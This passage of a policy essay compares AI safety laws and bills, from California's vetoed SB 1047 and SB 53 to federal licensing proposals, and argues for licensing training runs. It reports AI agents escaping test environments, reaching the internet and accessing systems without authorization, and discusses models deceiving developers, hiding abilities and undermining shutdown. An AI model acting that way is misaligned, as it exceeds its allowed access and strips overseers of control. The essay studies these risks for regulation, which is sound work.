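Newsom also feared that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security." The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

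The worry is more convincing for the models the bill did cover. If SB 1047 had been in force in September 2026, OpenAI's protocol would probably have repeated the mistaken assumption in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, and a published copy might have reassured Californians. An outside auditor with access to unredacted documents might have found the network gap, but the bill required audits only once a year.

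This argument depends on the public seeing the danger clearly without the bill. But the alternative was voluntary company policies, which can be just as falsely reassuring and which a company could drop at any time. SB 1047 would at least have made the protocol binding. False reassurance would be a greater worry with a license, because the public would take official approval to mean that the run had been shown to be safe. A licensing agency should therefore publish an estimate of how likely its approvals are to be wrong.

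### Where people use a system

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards even to "the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Regulating use makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device. But a general-purpose model uses the same weights to write a birthday poem and to attack a network, so nobody can build its harmless functions to one standard and its dangerous ones to another. Mowshowitz replied that the real choice was between ensuring such systems are built safely and restricting what people may do with unsafe ones, with no way to enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves."

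The 2026 incidents support Mowshowitz's view. The agents escaped while doing exercises set by their own developer, not while a customer was using the model in a hospital, a bank or another sensitive place, so a law about high-risk uses would not have applied. Newsom was right that SB 1047 would have imposed costs on models that mostly did harmless work, but a written protocol and a yearly audit would have added little to the budget of a company that spends more than $100 million on one training run.

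### Waiting for evidence

In his veto message, Newsom also said he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He mentioned guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk analyses state agencies were carrying out for critical infrastructure.

There was little evidence available in September 2024, when no known model had passed 10^26 operations and no developer had reported its agents breaking into another company. Wiener told KQED that the bill concerned "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today," such as shutting down the power grid or building a chemical weapon. These are examples of people misusing models, so they did not show that a model might act against its developer's wishes.

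*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that risks once thought hypothetical became documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorization. The report describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad policy if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait.

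The dilemma is worst for a sudden takeover, because the conclusive evidence might be the takeover itself. Waiting is safe only if smaller warnings come first. In 2026 they did, and two years passed without a catastrophe, so legislators can now write a better law than they could have in 2024. Newsom can fairly claim some credit for that. But because of the delay, nobody outside the companies could require precautions when the warnings arrived. OpenAI described its central system for halting research jobs only in November 2026, after an agent had reached the internet. SB 1047 would have required some kind of shutdown capability before training began.

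### What the three state laws kept

After the veto, Newsom turned to academic experts. In June 2025 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The report set out the "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 follows. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the government checks what they disclose.

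SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

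SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 overall but addresses loss of control more directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies must also describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around their oversight.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By February 2026, amendments had brought the law into line with SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and the bar on releases appears to have been removed. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It closely tracks the California and New York laws and adds a yearly outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI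 Safety Law*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and shutdown duties before a run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes, large developers | Yes, large developers | Yes, large developers |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
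| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All three laws leave out the duties tied to the start of a particular run. They also measure size by company revenue, whereas SB 1047 used the cost of the run. SB 1047 would have applied to a rich laboratory without customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, as soon as it planned a covered run, but the main duties in SB 53 would not apply until the laboratory's annual revenue passed $500 million.

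SB 53 also has much smaller fines, at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion run, compared with up to 10% for a first violation under SB 1047. But the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53 when a company breaks its own framework, even if no one has been hurt. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

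The three laws fit a pattern CSIS found in state bills up to June 2026, in which the strictest failed and modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports the elements it sees in all three laws, which it lists as published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. In an October 2026 comparison of the three laws, AEI concluded that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a strong argument against writing a particular test or security measure into a statute, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which left developers to design most of the precautions themselves.

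### Plans without a minimum standard

Because each company writes its own framework, a bad framework can satisfy the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but doesn't require the justification to be good.

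SB 1047 set a vague minimum standard for the safety protocol, which had to be good enough to meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. A licensing agency would have a firmer standard, since it could refuse an application with a poor plan.

The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so they don't supply the missing standard. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sensibly bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can require that the review take place on its premises and restrict copying. But qualified auditors may be hard to find. A Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered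 an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complained that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist." Illinois has until 2028 to develop that profession, and a licensing agency would need many of the same people.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Incident reports could provide warning before a takeover, but SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only near miss that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

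OpenAI's July break-in caused no known injuries, so whether SB 53 required a report depends on whether the agents' escape involved deceiving OpenAI. If an agent simply found an open network route, as one did in September, the law might not require a report. SB 1047 would have fitted both cases better. It would have required reports of a critical failure of technical controls, or of a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A company's lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the bill did not require anyone to have died.

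The Illinois Senate's version copies SB 53's definition of a reportable incident and shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Companies would still not have to report incidents outside that definition. A legislature that wants warnings of a takeover should require companies to report any escape from a test environment or any failed shutdown, even if it caused no harm.

The same Illinois text comes closest of these laws to setting a condition on training. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. "Develop" would presumably include training. But the duty applies to the company, not to each training run, so one current statement would presumably cover every run the company starts, however large. A developer that trains its models outside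 Illinois might need the statement only when it offers them in the state.

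## Choosing between notice, approval and prohibition in a statute

None of the three state laws lets an official refuse a training run. A national legislature could give officials that power, and federal drafts have come closer to doing so than the state laws have. The federal drafts differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Most, including those that give officials a discretionary veto, would let the developer go ahead, and only one would make the developer wait.

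### What a notice is worth

President Biden created a duty to report training runs through Executive Order 14110, without a new law from Congress, and President Trump ended it the same way. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, describes the federal measures that followed: an order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws, a request to Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard, and a voluntary framework in June 2026. An agency can't recruit good engineers for jobs that may disappear at the next election, so a reporting duty needs a statute.

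The EU requires developers to give notice, after which the European Commission can demand information and test the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, but it has no power to stop the training.

Notice also depends on the company admitting that it has something to report. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software written in the Ruby language, and has not said whether it told the Commission about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The institute attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about which incidents the AI Act covers. It wants regulators to interpret the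 duty according to its purpose and to give companies better reasons to report voluntarily.

A duty to give notice is harder to dispute when it depends on planned compute than when it depends on a serious incident, because a company can calculate whether a planned run exceeds a threshold but can argue for months about whether an incident was serious.

### A test that nobody can fail

S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would require developers to take part in federal tests before releasing a model above a compute threshold. The Department of Energy would run the program and could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused would face daily fines, even if it had released nothing.

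The bill sets no standard that a model has to meet. Officials would give the developer a report on the risks they found, and the developer could then release the model however badly the model had done.

The tests would at least address the relevant danger. Officials would estimate how likely a model is to cause certain incidents, including loss of control and "scheming behavior," which covers hiding its abilities and trying to undermine a shutdown. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary software bug would qualify.

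It is less clear whether the department could examine a run in progress. The bill counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, but it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold. A company could argue that no such system exists until the run has passed the threshold. If a court disagreed, the department could ask for plans and early checkpoints, though it still couldn't stop the run.

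Supporters could defend the bill as a first step toward something stronger. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring chips and cloud computing. The plan's options for preventing superintelligence could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach is close to the gradual learning that Carpenter and Ezell recommend, and it suits a danger that builds over years. It would be little use if the dangerous run started in the first year, while officials were still writing their plan. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no floor debate.

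### A veto at release

Five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney had already proposed a power to refuse approval. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A developer would have had to test its finished model with the office's own evaluation and submit the results before release.

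Suppose the office accepted a developer's notice on 1 March. It would have had until 30 May to finish its review and until 4 June to announce a refusal, with reasons. The developer could then have asked for a second review, which the office would have had to prioritize, or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had 90 days to decide. An appeal filed on 4 June would have been decided by 2 September.

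The procedure is careful, but its default favors release. The bill provided that the office "may" review a model, and it prohibited releasing only models that the office had already refused. Because it did not expressly require developers to wait, a developer could arguably have published a model's weights the day after sending its notice, and a later refusal could not have recalled them. The Commerce Secretary might have closed this gap through regulations on timing, which the bill allowed.

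The office also could not have considered a takeover directly, because the bill limited it to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks and barred it from requiring tests for anything else. A model that resisted shutdown would have passed unless it also posed one of those risks. Another bill introduced in Congress would test for loss of control, but it lacks the veto this one included.

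S. 5616 would have required developers to follow some federal standards during training, covering adversarial testing, including when they selected data, and protection of the weights against theft. But the bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States." A model in training has no users, unless the developer's own staff count, so a developer could have argued that the standards did not apply until the model was ready for release.

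Under Romney's bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Fines for other violations could have reached $1 million a day, which is the minimum daily fine in S. 2938. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after he introduced it.

Earlier in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a stricter model bill. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, it combined permits with a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. Its drafters seem to have wanted to control training as well as release, since officials can detect a release without monitoring hardware. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the bill.

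Newer drafts again place the veto at release. The Senate draft of September 2026 would add a duty of care, Stan reported, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators include Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of mid-September they had published no text, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Cruz said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, so their veto may have the same gap as S. 5616.

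A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, would make the government go to court instead. The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Imminent risk would be hard to prove for a finished model and nearly impossible to prove before training, when the model does not yet exist.

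### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) that combines notice, approval and prohibition.

In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) reports that Sanders's proposed ban would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, a developer would be like a license applicant whose agency had not opened yet.

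After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The license therefore belongs to the company, not the run. Similarly, an American bank needs a charter to open and examiners inspect it regularly, but the government doesn't approve each loan. A chartered AI developer would file a plan to begin each new run, and the bill's value as a check before training depends on whether the department's rules let officials reject that plan. If they do, the bill would in effect require a license for training. If not, it would require notice before training and approval before release.

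A charter has some advantages over a license for each run. Losing it would presumably stop everything a company trains, including the small experiments and rolling updates that a threshold for single runs misses. But officials with doubts about one plan might hesitate to close a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even if they would readily have refused a single application.

Sanders and Casar would also have the department monitor frontier systems at every stage, including after public release. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. This may be difficult because training can teach a model not to use an ability without removing it.

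The permanent ban covers any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary set a lower bar, covering systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. On a generous reading, companies may already sell such models. Even under the current definition, a court would need to know whether to compare a system with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

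The part about disempowering humanity directly addresses the takeover worry, but officials would find it very hard to apply. They can't test for that ability by letting a system try, so they would have to infer it from narrower tests, which require a trained model.

The bill is meant to catch the danger earlier by banning systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics." As Roll Call describes them, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The list could work like the halt conditions in a license, with the developer testing each checkpoint and stopping training at the first sign of a listed characteristic. But the wording needs work. It could cover a chatbot that can write a convincing liar in a short story, since that takes some capacity to deceive. A literal reading could also miss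 the feedback loop behind most accounts of fast takeover, because a model that writes most of the code for its successor is arguably not modifying itself.

The penalties are the heaviest in any of these texts. Individuals could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which means being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

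Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike people who build a bomb, researchers who start a large training run can't be sure what abilities the result will have. The pause avoids this problem because researchers can count operations in advance. S. 5616 avoided it too, by reserving prison for people who released a model after the government had told them not to. If a training license carries criminal penalties, they should apply to acts that staff can recognize at the time, such as starting without approval or exceeding an approved compute budget.

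### Arguments over the pause

Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Casar argued that no other industry is governed only by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Food & Water Watch, which runs the petition *Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also supports the bill.

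Opponents object most to pausing alone, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. They have a point about timing. S. 5616 would have allowed 180 days to set up a single office inside an existing department, and a year to write its rules. A new cabinet department would probably need at least as long. The pause could therefore last at least twice as long as the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither would necessarily take effect in time.

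Someone who thinks the next few runs could end human control would accept that loss, because a lead in building such a system is worth nothing. President Trump takes the opposite view. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said at the United Nations in the week of the bill's introduction. (The president uses "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the two sides were not quite talking about the same thing.)

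Politics would also heavily influence when the pause ended. The Senate could prolong it for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and Congress could do the same by refusing to fund the department. An impatient president, on the other hand, might end it early by declaring a handful of staff sufficient. A drafter could reduce this risk by listing the posts that must be filled and the rules that must be in force before the pause ends.

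Other critics dislike creating a new department. On 1 and 2 September, all 20 members of the G20 endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI and favor applying each sector's existing rules, Forkast reported. This advice is reasonable for hiring tools and medical devices, but no existing sector regulator is responsible for an unreleased model that escapes its developer's test environment, as happened at OpenAI in July.

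Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach." Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

### Supervising companies without licensing them

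The main alternative in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026 with bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards (public summaries of what a model can do), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The article mentions no government approval step. Duties would depend on the developer's size, and coverage on how much a company invests in AI research and development, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed a year earlier. Franklin argued that this leaves start-ups alone.

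An earlier draft by the same sponsor began to set a firmer standard. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists definitions for independent verification organizations and for acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. If regulators specified those levels, auditors would have a standard to apply, which the state laws don't give them.

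The table compares what each text requires at the two points where a government could step in.

| Text | Before training | Before release | If officials do nothing | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Notice, security reports | Test results | Run and release go ahead | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Notice | Evaluation, risk mitigation | Run and release go ahead | In force |
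| S. 2938 | Perhaps information on request | Federal tests | Release goes ahead after the tests | Not passed |
| S. 5616 | Testing and security standards | Notice, possible veto | Release goes ahead | Expired January 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then company charter and plans | Approval | Pause continues; later, no release | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | No approval | Model cards, audits | Run and release go ahead | Not passed |
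| Senate draft | Duty of care in design | Possible veto, court challenge | Release appears to go ahead | No text published by mid-September |

Only the Sanders and Casar bill would make a developer wait for officials who are slow or overwhelmed.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies and has advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that the United States already licenses frontier models without a licensing law. When the White House blocked Anthropic from expanding access to its Mythos model, Ball called the result "a licensing regime — informal, highly improvised, but a licensing regime nonetheless," according to MindStudio's *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*. SmarterX, an AI education company, summarizes a later essay in which Ball makes the same argument about the June executive order. The testing program is officially voluntary,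 but Ball thinks developers in practice need the government's approval before they release a model.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, explains how a voluntary program can become compulsory. Under the June order, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, a developer can ask whether its unreleased model qualifies, and officials help choose the partners who get it early. A company that stays out risks displeasing those officials, who have shown that they will use export controls.

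When the government eased its controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5, it let only American organizations it had approved use the model, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. The magazine quotes Ball describing federal policy as moving within weeks from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque."

The cost to developers is considerable. In another essay, quoted by Willison (2026), Ball points out that AI companies earn back their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasts six months, a 90-day review like the one in S. 5616 could take up half of it. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve.

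This argument applies with less force to a training license, because before a run there is no finished model losing its lead over competitors.

Ball's complaint about opacity would apply to any licensing scheme that copied the current practice. As long as the framework that the Center for American Progress criticized stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike, or whether a company's political connections affected which customers got its model. S. 5616 would have been much better on this point because it required a deadline, an explanation and a way to appeal.

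Discretion still has some merit. When officials acted on Anthropic's models in June, Congress had not written a statute for the problem. A sudden danger will probably be one that nobody listed in advance, and an agency that could act only on listed dangers might be unable to respond. A statute could let the agency issue emergency orders that take effect at once, provided it gives written reasons within a few days. Each order would lapse after thirty days unless the agency had completed an ordinary review. MIRI's draft treaty would handle urgent changes to its thresholds in much the same way.

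Courts would probably expect rules of this kind. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* finds that equal protection and substantive due process, which limits what a government may do even when its procedures are fair, pose minimal obstacles to licensing models. It finds more litigation risk in free speech, administrative law and procedural fairness.

Ball would instead have government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. That would make the system more predictable, but nobody in government could stop a run, and a company with a weak framework would pass. The faults Ball describes come from using power without published rules, so they are a better reason to write the rules down than to give up the power.

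### Turning a release veto into a training license

S. 5616 is probably the best existing text for a drafter to start from because it already provides for an office, deadlines and appeals, but it would need several changes.

The statute would have to cover developers once they plan a training run. The bill applied to a model that "is trained" above the threshold and has American users, so a drafter would replace both conditions with an intention to train above the threshold. Developers would then owe their security duties before training begins.

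The default would also have to change, so that a developer could not start until the office had approved the run. Some permitting laws treat an application as approved if the deadline passes without a decision, but here that would let through runs that an overwhelmed office had not had time to examine. It would be safer to let the developer ask a court to order the office to decide, without letting the court make the decision itself.

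The office's evaluation needs a finished model, so before training, applicants would instead submit results from trial runs, a security inspection and a shutdown drill. The statute would also have to let the office consider loss of control. A drafter could borrow the wording of S. 2938's clauses on systems that hide their abilities or undermine oversight or shutdown, but should leave out the clause that covers every system that disobeys an instruction.

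Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 incidents would have counted as deployment, so a drafter who wanted to cover them would have to add staff use to the definition.

Both bills also leave changes to the compute threshold to Congress. Under S. 2938, a new definition would take effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution, and under S. 5616 the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes, at least every two years. Because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, the office should be able to lower the threshold on its own, subject to reversal by Congress.

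S. 5616 authorized $50 million for the office, or $2.5 million per application at about 20 applications a year. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would be enough to repeat the applicant's $700,000 trial run independently and still pay the reviewers. For a run ten times larger, repeating the trial alone would cost about $7 million, so the largest applicants should have to pay for the repeat themselves.
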